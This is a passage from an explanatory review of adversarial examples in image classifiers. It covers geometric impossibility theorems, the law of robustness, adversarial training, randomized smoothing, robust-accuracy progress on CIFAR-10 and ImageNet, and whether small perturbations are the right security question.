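Roughly doubling the average distance to the nearest error, from 0.10 to 0.21, requires an error rate 10,000 times lower. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure a network's error rate, the average distance was close to the maximum that the bound allows at that rate.

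The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors. One of the three designs always has an ellipsoid as its boundary, so the researchers could check it exactly. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors and had no adversarial examples. After training on one million, its boundary had the wrong width along 325 of its 500 axes, but these errors nearly always cancelled out on random points, so its estimated error rate was only 10⁻²⁰. Robust classification is therefore possible in this problem, but extremely high accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

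The same geometry explains why random noise seldom causes such errors. A random step of length 0.10 on the sphere changes a point's height by only about 0.0045, so it rarely reaches the cap. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, analysed two classes spread over balls of radius 1. If both classes are spread evenly in 10,000 dimensions and the centres are 0.1 apart, their formulas show that a flat boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies fewer than two points in a million. A crafted change of length 0.1 pushes virtually every point across the boundary, but a random change of length up to 0.5 causes an error less than 0.4% of the time. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on noisy images greatly reduced accuracy and gave little protection against attacks.

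### From spheres to images

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument beyond spheres in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They proved that in any space with this kind of concentration, no classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, can be robust. Their theorem covers many cases, including normally distributed inputs and inputs spread evenly over a cube.

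The cube matters because an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 is a point in a d-dimensional cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered a class of images to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let h be the highest density of this class, where a class spread evenly over the cube has h = 1. The classifier gets a random image of the class wrong, either as it stands or after some change of Euclidean length at most ρ, with probability at least

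1 − h·exp(−2πρ²)/(2πρ).

If h = 1 and ρ = 1, this probability is 99.97%. A change of length 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by less than one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

But real images are far from evenly spread. If CIFAR-sized images used only half of the brightness range for each of their 3,072 values, h would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ρ reached about 18, a third of the brightness range per value. Photographs are much more restricted than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

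The theorem is also weak for the usual perturbation set, which limits the change to each pixel. For example, a classifier that only checks whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5 splits the cube in half. An adversary who can change every pixel by up to 0.03 can alter its answer on only 6% of images drawn uniformly from the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limits depend on the data and on what the adversary may do. They agreed with Tanay and Griffin that the number of pixels is not itself the cause. When they enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, the images had about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 photographs, but networks trained on the photographs were still much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They attributed the difference to photographs being more varied, and therefore more spread out, than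 digits.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) allows for images that fill only a small part of the cube. It assumes that a generator turns k random numbers from a normal distribution into an image and stretches any change to those numbers by at most a factor L. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for at least 83% of images, a change of length 2L is enough to alter the classifier's output. On the paper's scale, a typical image has length about √k, so if L = 1 and k = 10,000, a typical image has length about 100 and the change has length 2.

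They also derived a form of transfer between networks. If two ten-class networks disagree on only 4% of images and the classes are equally common, then for at least 75% of images, a single change of length 2L alters both networks' answers.

### Why people are a problem for these theorems

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues holds for every classifier, including a person. They concluded that either small changes to images can fool people too, or a smooth generator with many random inputs is a poor model of natural images. Bubeck and colleagues took the apparent robustness of human vision as evidence that L would have to be very large for real photographs, in which case the theorem allows robust classifiers.

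*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines what a distribution must be like for a robust classifier to exist. If a classifier withstands all changes of length ρ on most images of a class, those images must lie more than ρ inside the region it assigns to the class. In high dimensions, removing even a thin outer layer from a region removes almost all of its volume. For example, shrinking a 500-dimensional ball from radius 1 to radius 0.9 leaves only about 10⁻²³ of its volume. So unless the classifier does well by nearly always giving the same answer, most images of at least one class must fit into an exponentially small part of the space.

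Pal and colleagues also proved a version of Yang and colleagues' result on separated classes, for classes that lie mostly in their own small regions and rarely come close to one another. They suggest that photographs are probably concentrated in this way, since people classify them robustly. The theorems about evenly spread data would then be correct but would not apply to photographs.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the geometric explanation on real images by looking for a region that contains 1% of MNIST images but is as far as possible from the rest. They found one at an average distance of 6.59, whereas the errors of an ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of images were 1.3 away. A set of errors can be far from most MNIST images because the images vary much more in some directions than in others. This isn't possible on a sphere, which is the same in every direction.

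*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) applied a similar test to several image collections and concluded that concentration was not the only cause.

 

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) then refined the estimate with a better search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8/255, they found a possible set of errors that leaves more than 93% of images out of the adversary's reach. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so geometry alone doesn't account for most of its failures.

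This search ignores the images' labels, so it doesn't show that any learnable classifier would make its errors in that region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the true limits can't be understood without the labels.

### Robust classifiers that no efficient algorithm can find

Even if a robust classifier exists and the training data are enough to identify it, an algorithm may take too long to find it. Bubeck and colleagues constructed tasks in which the robust pattern is hidden to prove that this can happen.

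Suppose, for example, that along one secret direction, inputs with label 0 take the values 1 and −1 equally often, while inputs with label 1 take the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. In every perpendicular direction, both classes are standard normal noise. Along the secret direction, both classes have average 0, variance 1 and average cube 0, just like the noise. An algorithm that uses only averages, variances and correlations therefore can't tell the classes apart or find the direction. Someone who knows the direction can label every input correctly, even after the input is moved by any distance up to 0.36.

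We can also give the task an easy but fragile solution by adding one more value to each input, 0.01 for label 1 and −0.01 for label 0. An ordinary learner quickly finds this value and makes no errors, but an adversary can reverse its sign by changing it by 0.02.

The tasks of Bubeck and colleagues hide the classes in several directions at once and match many more of these averages. They proved three things about them:

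- An efficient algorithm can learn an accurate classifier, and a simple linear one is enough.
- The number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier grows only polynomially with d, if computing time doesn't matter.
- Any algorithm in the "statistical query" model needs exponentially many steps to learn a robust classifier, even for small ρ.

In the statistical query model, the learner asks for the average of some function over the whole distribution and gets an answer that may be slightly wrong. It never sees individual examples. Logistic regression, SVMs and the gradient methods used to train neural networks all fit this description. The hidden tasks are hard because a high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and a query about one reveals almost nothing about most of the others.

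Some algorithms fall outside the model, such as the nearest-neighbour method, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. Bubeck and colleagues expect this method to fail too, because an input's distances to the two classes have very similar distributions. They also note that the only known problems that are exponentially hard in this model but efficiently solvable by other means involve systems of linear equations over finite fields, and their tasks don't resemble those problems.

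Bubeck and colleagues chose distributions that hide the robust pattern, and nobody has shown that photographs hide patterns such as the visible shape of a cat in a similar way. Human vision shows that a robust classifier can run on limited resources, but the theorem is about learning one, and evolution may have done part of the learning for humans. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 47% in 2018 to about 74% in 2024, so practical algorithms had not reached a computational limit in 2018, though they may still reach one.

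### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proposed that networks may simply be too small. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz bound L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a change to its input. Suppose a network with p parameters is trained on m examples with partly random labels, and fits them more closely than the noise should allow. Under certain assumptions about the data and the network, they proved that L is at least of the order of

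√(m·d/p).

A network needs only about m parameters to fit m labels, but about m·d to fit them smoothly. For 50,000 CIFAR-sized images, m·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, L would be at least 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters and at least 10 for one with 1.5 million. The bound falls to 1 only at about 150 million parameters.

The proof resembles the counting argument for ERM. It starts with a single function f with Lipschitz bound L and random labels, each 1 or −1. The inputs where f equals 1 must be at least 2/L away from those where it equals −1. By concentration of measure, one of two sets this far apart must have probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all m random labels is therefore at most about exp(−m·d/L²). For N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N·exp(−m·d/L²). A network with p parameters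 can represent roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably, so p must be at least about m·d/L² for one of them to be likely to fit.

About m·d parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. With that many, a function can store every training example and place a small, smooth bump of the right sign around each. This function fits the training data perfectly but is useless on images far from all the stored ones. The law therefore concerns only how smoothly a function fits the training data, and a smooth fit doesn't guarantee robust accuracy on new images.

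Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. If d is the number of pixels, the law predicts that 47 million parameters are needed. But digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, and an effective dimension between 15 and 150 lowers the prediction to between one and ten million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about one billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

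The theorem requires noisy labels. Without noise, a small, smooth network might fit the data perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that the theorem doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. L measures the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any real image.

The law also depends on the assumption that inputs behave like points on a sphere or come from a mixture of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to m may be enough. The corresponding lower bound on L, which holds for every distribution, is of order m^(1/d). For 50,000 CIFAR-sized images, m^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound barely restricts L.

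Two papers from 2026 extend the law. In the first, *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced L with the average distance from an input to the classifier's boundary. They did so because a classifier outputs labels, whose Lipschitz bound is undefined at the boundary, and because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies L by ten without changing any label. They proved that a classifier with about m parameters that fits noisy training labels must have a small average distance, of order 1/√d, and that a large average distance again requires about m·d parameters. Average distance is closer to robust error than L is, because it describes typical inputs instead of the place where the scores change fastest. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances. The theorem still requires noisy labels and sphere-like data.

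The other extension concerns robust error on fresh data. Bubeck and Sellke had called its relation to the law "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network that fits noisy labels smoothly has a higher robust error on fresh data than on its training data. Suppose the noise has an average square of 0.04, the network fits the training labels exactly, and an adversary can change the network's output by at most L·ρ = 0.1. The adversary can then raise the average squared error on the training data to at most 0.01, but on fresh data this error is at least 0.04 even without an attack, because the noise is unpredictable.

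More and colleagues used this gap to derive a lower bound on L. Over the whole class of smooth functions, the bound has the same order as before, m^(1/d). Among functions with small error, it also depends on ρ. The result connects the two ideas but doesn't show how large a robust image classifier must be, because m^(1/d) is so close to 1 for images.

### Training can pass over robust networks

A network large enough to be robust can still end up fragile. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, for any fixed depth and any width. But training changes the weights, so this result doesn't explain why trained networks are fragile.

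Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied trained networks with one hidden layer in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. The training inputs have length √d, where d is the input dimension, and are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random points in high dimensions are. One robust network for such data has a separate hidden unit for each training example, and each unit responds only near its example. If d = 10,000, the inputs have length 100, and this network withstands changes of length up to about 25 on every training example.

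Gradient training doesn't find this network. In an idealized version with infinitely small steps, once the network labels all the training examples correctly, it approaches a solution that satisfies the conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that every such solution is fragile. The sum of the training inputs labeled 1 minus the sum of those labeled −1 gives a direction, and a short step along it or against it changes the network's answer on every training example. If the two labels are about equally common, the step has length of order √(d/m). When m grows in proportion to d, this length stays constant, while the robust network's tolerance grows as √d.

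The direction depends only on the training data, so the same change fools every network of this kind trained on those data, whatever its width. This is another explanation of transfer, but it doesn't cover the 2013 split-data test, in which the networks were trained on separate images.

The theorem requires that there be fewer training examples than input dimensions, or at least that the network fit only a few of them with the minimum margin. In the researchers' experiments, the same kind of change still flipped almost all labels even when there were far more training examples than dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues had seen something similar on their spheres when they started the ellipsoid network from a setting with no errors. Ordinary training for 1,000 steps lowered the average loss but made the worst case much worse, and the network then had adversarial examples.

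These results support the fourth reason Bubeck and colleagues list, that no one has found the right algorithm. They concern ordinary training, so adversarial training or some other method might still reach the robust solution.

### How much of the input space does a network call "cat"?

Concentration of measure concerns how the data are spread. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues instead looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the set of images that a trained network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard network, this set has far more dimensions than the set of real photographs.

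They collected members of the set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence was high enough. To estimate the set's dimension, they used the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. It is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and 3,072 if they are CIFAR-sized images that vary equally in all directions. This measure gave the figure of about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

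Even the most robust of the 18 networks compared had a participation ratio of about 250. For the classes where this ratio was lowest, between 80 and 140, some of the adjusted noise images looked recognizably like a dog, horse or deer. For standard networks, the images still looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues also calculated how dimension affects distance when the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid. In this model, a higher-dimensional set is closer to every point. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072.

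For real networks, fragility could also cause the high measured dimension rather than result from it, because of how the researchers collected their samples. If a network is fragile, a tiny adjustment to random noise is enough to make the network confidently label it "cat". The sample is then still almost pure noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. A fragile network would therefore have a high measured dimension whatever made it fragile. In a strict sense, the dimension is 3,072 for every network, since a network's confidence varies continuously and a small enough change in any direction keeps it above 90%. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread, which depends partly on how far the search had to move them.

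The correlation between low dimension and high robust accuracy shows that robust networks confidently accept a less varied set of images, though even the best of them accept far more than people would. But it doesn't establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks specifically to have a lower dimension, so doing that and then measuring robust accuracy would be a more direct test.

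## Has the theory helped anyone build more robust classifiers?

Theory has helped, but less than one might expect from the number of theorems. Two kinds of defence, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, have held up. Adversarial training has produced the best measured robust accuracy on photographs, and its present form comes from robust optimization, a field much older than deep learning. Randomized smoothing is slow and protects only against smaller changes to the image, but it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated distance can succeed.

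### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step attacks in 2014 because those attacks were fast. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did the same on ImageNet and made networks resistant to one-step attacks. They also found that the trained networks sometimes classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, an effect they called "label leaking". The attack uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so the change contains traces of the label, and the networks had learned to use them.

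Mądry and colleagues started by defining robustness as a goal, rather than from a particular attack. They used robust optimization, which looks for the decision whose worst outcome is least bad and which they trace back to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. For a network, this means minimizing the maximum loss under attack. Globerson and Roweis had solved such a problem in 2006 for linear classifiers facing an adversary who deletes features. In 2015, two groups formulated a version for neural networks, but they used only one-step attacks. One of them reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary allowed more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could achieve that accuracy.

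Their own method repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. Pick a random point in the perturbation set of a training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ρ from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, seven times for CIFAR-10 or 40 times for MNIST.
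5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

Steps 1 to 4 approximate the maximum using a search called projected gradient descent (PGD), which is similar to the one Biggio and colleagues used in 2013. Step 5 works towards the minimum.

Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies ignoring that change. Suppose a network has one weight w and the adversary has two options, one giving a loss of 3w and the other a loss of 1 − w. Near w = 1, the first option is worse, so the maximum loss is 3w and its slope can be computed without the second option. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for these networks, but in the experiments the maximum loss still fell steadily during training.

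The method also depends on the search finding a perturbation close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence was experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated, worse perturbations might exist.

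With a large ρ, one-step training failed the same kind of test, producing networks with no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made networks of the same size accurate.

### Why so many other defences failed

Most other defences later failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke most heuristic defences. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds that mostly proved ineffective, including cleaning the input before classification, adding randomness and reducing the detail in the image.

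Some of these defences hid the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values, the network's output changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient then makes no progress, even if an adversarial example is close by. The defence looks strong until someone designs an attack that doesn't need that gradient. Some inventors tried such attacks on their own defences, but other researchers still broke many of those defences with better attacks.

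Even when a defence works, its measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the measurement is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. One of the networks in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) had a larger drop, from 71.08% under 20 steps of PGD to 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

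Watching how an attack progresses doesn't always show how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks that classified pictures of clothing. The average loss rose in much the same way for two adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies were quite different.

To make results comparable, researchers now mostly test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank networks and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Its organizers started it because, despite more than 3,000 papers on the subject, it was unclear which approaches only appeared to work.

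### A vote with a certificate

Randomized smoothing avoids this uncertainty by proving that an answer can't change within a certain distance of the original image. To label an image using any classifier f, it makes many copies, adds separate random noise to each and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Let p₁ be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change of Euclidean length less than

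ρ = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and the other 10% "cat". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so ρ = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

This holds because an adversary who moves the image by a length r moves all the noisy copies by the same amount, and most of the new cloud of copies overlaps with the old one. The attack does the most harm if all the points that f classifies as "cat" lie beyond a flat surface perpendicular to the move. Even then, the share of "dog" votes after the move is Φ(1.28 − r/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This share is 61% for r = 0.5 and reaches 50% only at r = 0.64.

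Gilmer and colleagues' bound for spheres also uses Φ⁻¹ to convert a probability into a distance, but it limits how far away a classifier's errors can be, whereas the bound here guarantees a minimum distance.

The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a large neural network. This was a major advantage in 2019, because methods that check a network exactly had not scaled beyond moderate sizes, and bounds based on how much a network can amplify a change to its input were very loose. Cohen and colleagues also proved that their formula can't be improved without knowing more about f, because for any change longer than the formula's limit, some classifier with the same vote shares would be fooled.

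Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. The sample size also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

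| Certified radius (Euclidean length) | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Standard accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. On ImageNet, an adversary is usually allowed to change each value in a 224 by 224 colour image by up to 4/255, which permits a total change of Euclidean length 6.1. A certified radius of 0.5 covers only a small part of the changes allowed, so the 49% isn't comparable with robust accuracy measured at 4/255.

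Shortly before the proofs, other researchers had proposed similar votes over noisy copies as heuristic defences. Lecuyer and colleagues then proved a guarantee with tools from differential privacy, the mathematics of protecting individuals' data. Li and colleagues improved the guarantee before Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the method and applies it to an adversary who changes the labels of training examples.

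### Robust accuracy since 2017

Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach". Progress since then has been slower than this suggests. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8/255, measured with AutoAttack or a similar set of attacks.

| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against PGD | 44% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra photographs | 59.53% |
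| 2020 | Larger network, averaged weights | 65.88% |
| 2021 | Generated images instead of extra photographs | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better image generator | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million different generated images | 73.71% |
| 2024 | Adjustment to the network's features after training | 75.28% |

Carmon and colleagues had measured the 2019 network at 62.5% with a weaker attack. The last entry, by Amini and colleagues, has the same design as the network Bartoldson and colleagues used to reach 73.71%.

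This was still the best result when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard's newest entry dated from 2024, which could mean either that progress had stopped or that researchers had moved on to other problems. The best robust accuracy was 62.12% on ImageNet at ρ = 4/255, and 44.78% at ρ = 8/255 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

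Making a classifier robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The leading robust network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary one.

Robust accuracy remains below 100% partly because some altered images in the test no longer clearly show the labelled object. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out these images, 727 in all, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. Their estimate for people also rose, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network was still about 17 points behind.

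### Data, size, computing power and better training

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks in 2020 to measure what each change contributed. They started with a network that had 36 million parameters, was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and had a robust accuracy of 50.80%.

- Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs raised this by 7.6 points.
- Using a network with 186 million parameters instead raised it by 2.1 points.
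- Replacing standard adversarial training with TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their analysis of robust error, raised it by 1.1 points.
- Averaging the network's weights over the course of training helped about as much as TRADES.

Their best networks combined several changes and reached 57.20% without extra photographs and 65.88% with them. The extra photographs added about eight points whether the network was the basic one or the best one, which is more than half of the total gain of 15 points.

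In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings and fitted a model to predict robust accuracy from those settings. The most useful predictors were whether training included generated images, which loss it used and how many parameters the network had. When training included generated images, the choice of loss mattered less and network size mattered more. This suggests that some of the benefit of losses like TRADES comes from making better use of scarce data.

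They also fitted a formula in which the best robust accuracy is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01. Under this formula, ten times as much computation raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much, although this figure is very sensitive to rounding in the exponent.

But Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million generated images, and the result depends on how researchers use the computation. Four months later, Bartoldson and colleagues published formulas showing that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million parameters.

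Even so, their formulas predict diminishing returns. Training their best network to sort 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb they use for language models, this is at least a fortieth of the computation needed to train Llama 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Adversarial training takes so much computation partly because a ten-step attack makes each training update require about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

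### Do vision-language models still fail?

CIFAR-10 networks are tiny by current standards, but the evidence suggests that even models trained on far more images aren't robust without special training.

CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, scores how well a picture matches a caption. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their noise-image experiment on CLIP, adjusting the noise until its score for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple caption, and noise about 0.25. The adjusted images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs, so they must still have been mostly noise. Yet CLIP scored them as better matches than real photographs. A caption of random letters gave similar results. This experiment doesn't measure robust accuracy on photographs, but the researchers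 cite 2021 work that found ordinary adversarial examples for CLIP.

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. It labelled 44% of them correctly, while the three people in the study averaged about 64%. The attack had not targeted GPT-4, so one designed for it might lower its accuracy further, but some of its errors may have come from the small size of the images.

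Training on more images doesn't reliably make a model more robust, even to ordinary damage such as blur and random noise. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 models on a standard set of damaged photographs. PaliGemma, a vision-language model trained on about 22 billion images, had a failure rate of 32.2%, compared with 9.6% for the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model trained on 142 million images. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, but it shows that a huge training set isn't enough to make a model robust.

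### Which theorems came before the gains?

Adding training data is the best example of theory leading to a practical gain. In 2019, two groups used Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model to argue for adding unlabelled images, and then confirmed the benefit on photographs. But the theory did not predict that images generated from the original 50,000 training images would help about as much as new photographs.

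TRADES also came directly from a theoretical analysis. Its gain was small but lasting, and Bartoldson and colleagues still used it for their record network in 2024.

Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that robust networks need to be larger, four years before the law of robustness offered an explanation. The success of the network with 79 million parameters also shows that a lack of parameters did not limit the previous record.

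The Gaussian model still influences new methods. Wang and colleagues used it in 2026 to argue for training a network to give consistent answers on related images. Their proof assumes that the additional images are new, independent examples, so it doesn't cover the altered copies of training images that methods of this kind use in practice. Their method improved the balance between standard and robust accuracy in experiments, but this is only weak support for the theorem. Part of the improvement came from weakening the attack on training images that were already close to the boundary, which they found experimentally to raise standard accuracy while barely affecting robust accuracy.

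The theorems about VC dimension and computational hardness have not contributed to any of the gains in the table. The 2026 proofs suggest an experiment, which is to test the vote among adversarially trained networks that Hanneke and Shaeiri propose. The leading entries in all four categories that Bunzel examined are single networks. One entry on the leaderboard, MixedNUTS, combines two classifiers, but only one is robust, and they are combined to recover standard accuracy. Voting would multiply the computation needed for training, so a fair test would compare the vote with a single network trained with the same total computation.

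## What does the episode imply for theory meant to catch safety failures early?

To catch a failure early, theorists have to pose the right question, prove that the failure occurs in a model that resembles real systems, reach the people who build those systems, and give them a remedy. With adversarial examples, theorists fell short at every step before December 2013 and have completed only some since.

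| Step | Before December 2013 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Pose the question | Researchers asked about spam, deleted pixels and small shifts, mostly for linear classifiers | Robust error is a standard measure, but researchers dispute which changes an adversary should be allowed |
| Prove the failure | No proof that accurate classifiers tend to be fragile | Many proofs from 2018 on, mostly for artificial data |
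| Reach the builders | Little effect on deep learning | Almost immediate |
| Supply a remedy | Robust training for linear classifiers | Adversarial training and randomized smoothing, both partial |

The missing proof is the most surprising gap, because the proof is easy for linear classifiers. The argument that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 requires only adding up the absolute values of a classifier's weights, which anyone working on linear classifiers in the 1990s could have done.

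Few people had a reason to try. Goodfellow pointed out in his 2018 keynote lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, that most machine learning research had traditionally relied on the i.i.d. assumption. Under that assumption, nobody picks test images to cause errors.

Such a proof might not have persuaded the people who built deep networks, either. Some security researchers believed until 2013 that nonlinear classifiers were safer, and a theorem about linear ones would not have changed their minds. The proofs of 2018 have a similar weakness, since photographs may not resemble two Gaussian classes or two spheres. But the failure was well known by then, so even a doubtful model could help explain it, whereas a theorem meant as a warning has to convince people who have not yet seen the failure.

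Globerson and Roweis had already presented their worst-case training at a leading machine learning conference, but that was not enough to reach the people building classifiers. The 2013 result spread faster partly because some of its discoverers built deep networks themselves. People could also understand it without mathematics, since anyone can see that a photograph labelled "ostrich" shows something else.

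### Were small perturbations the right problem?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defences had no clear connection to security. They sorted attackers by the inputs they can use:

- a change to a given input that nobody could notice;
- any change that keeps the content, such as cropping a pirated boxing match to get it past a copyright filter;
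- any input that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguise worn past security guards;
- any input that carries certain content, such as a spam email with an advertisement in it;
- any input at all, such as whatever unlocks a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real attack in which the change had to be unnoticeable, although more than fifty papers on defences had studied something close to that case. Those papers often used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

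Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Nobody had yet broken it under those rules. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change the background without limit, but not the digit or the pixels close to it. The network's accuracy fell to zero, although a person could still read the digits. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

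An attacker who doesn't mind which image fails can submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Robust training makes this easier because it usually lowers standard accuracy. The attacker would need about 16 images on average against the leading robust network on CIFAR-10, which mislabels 6.4% of unaltered images, and about 200 against the best ordinary network, which mislabels 0.5%.

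Which network is safer therefore depends on who is likely to attack it and how. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a robust network was a better choice than an ordinary one only if attackers using small perturbations were present at least 7.1% of the time.

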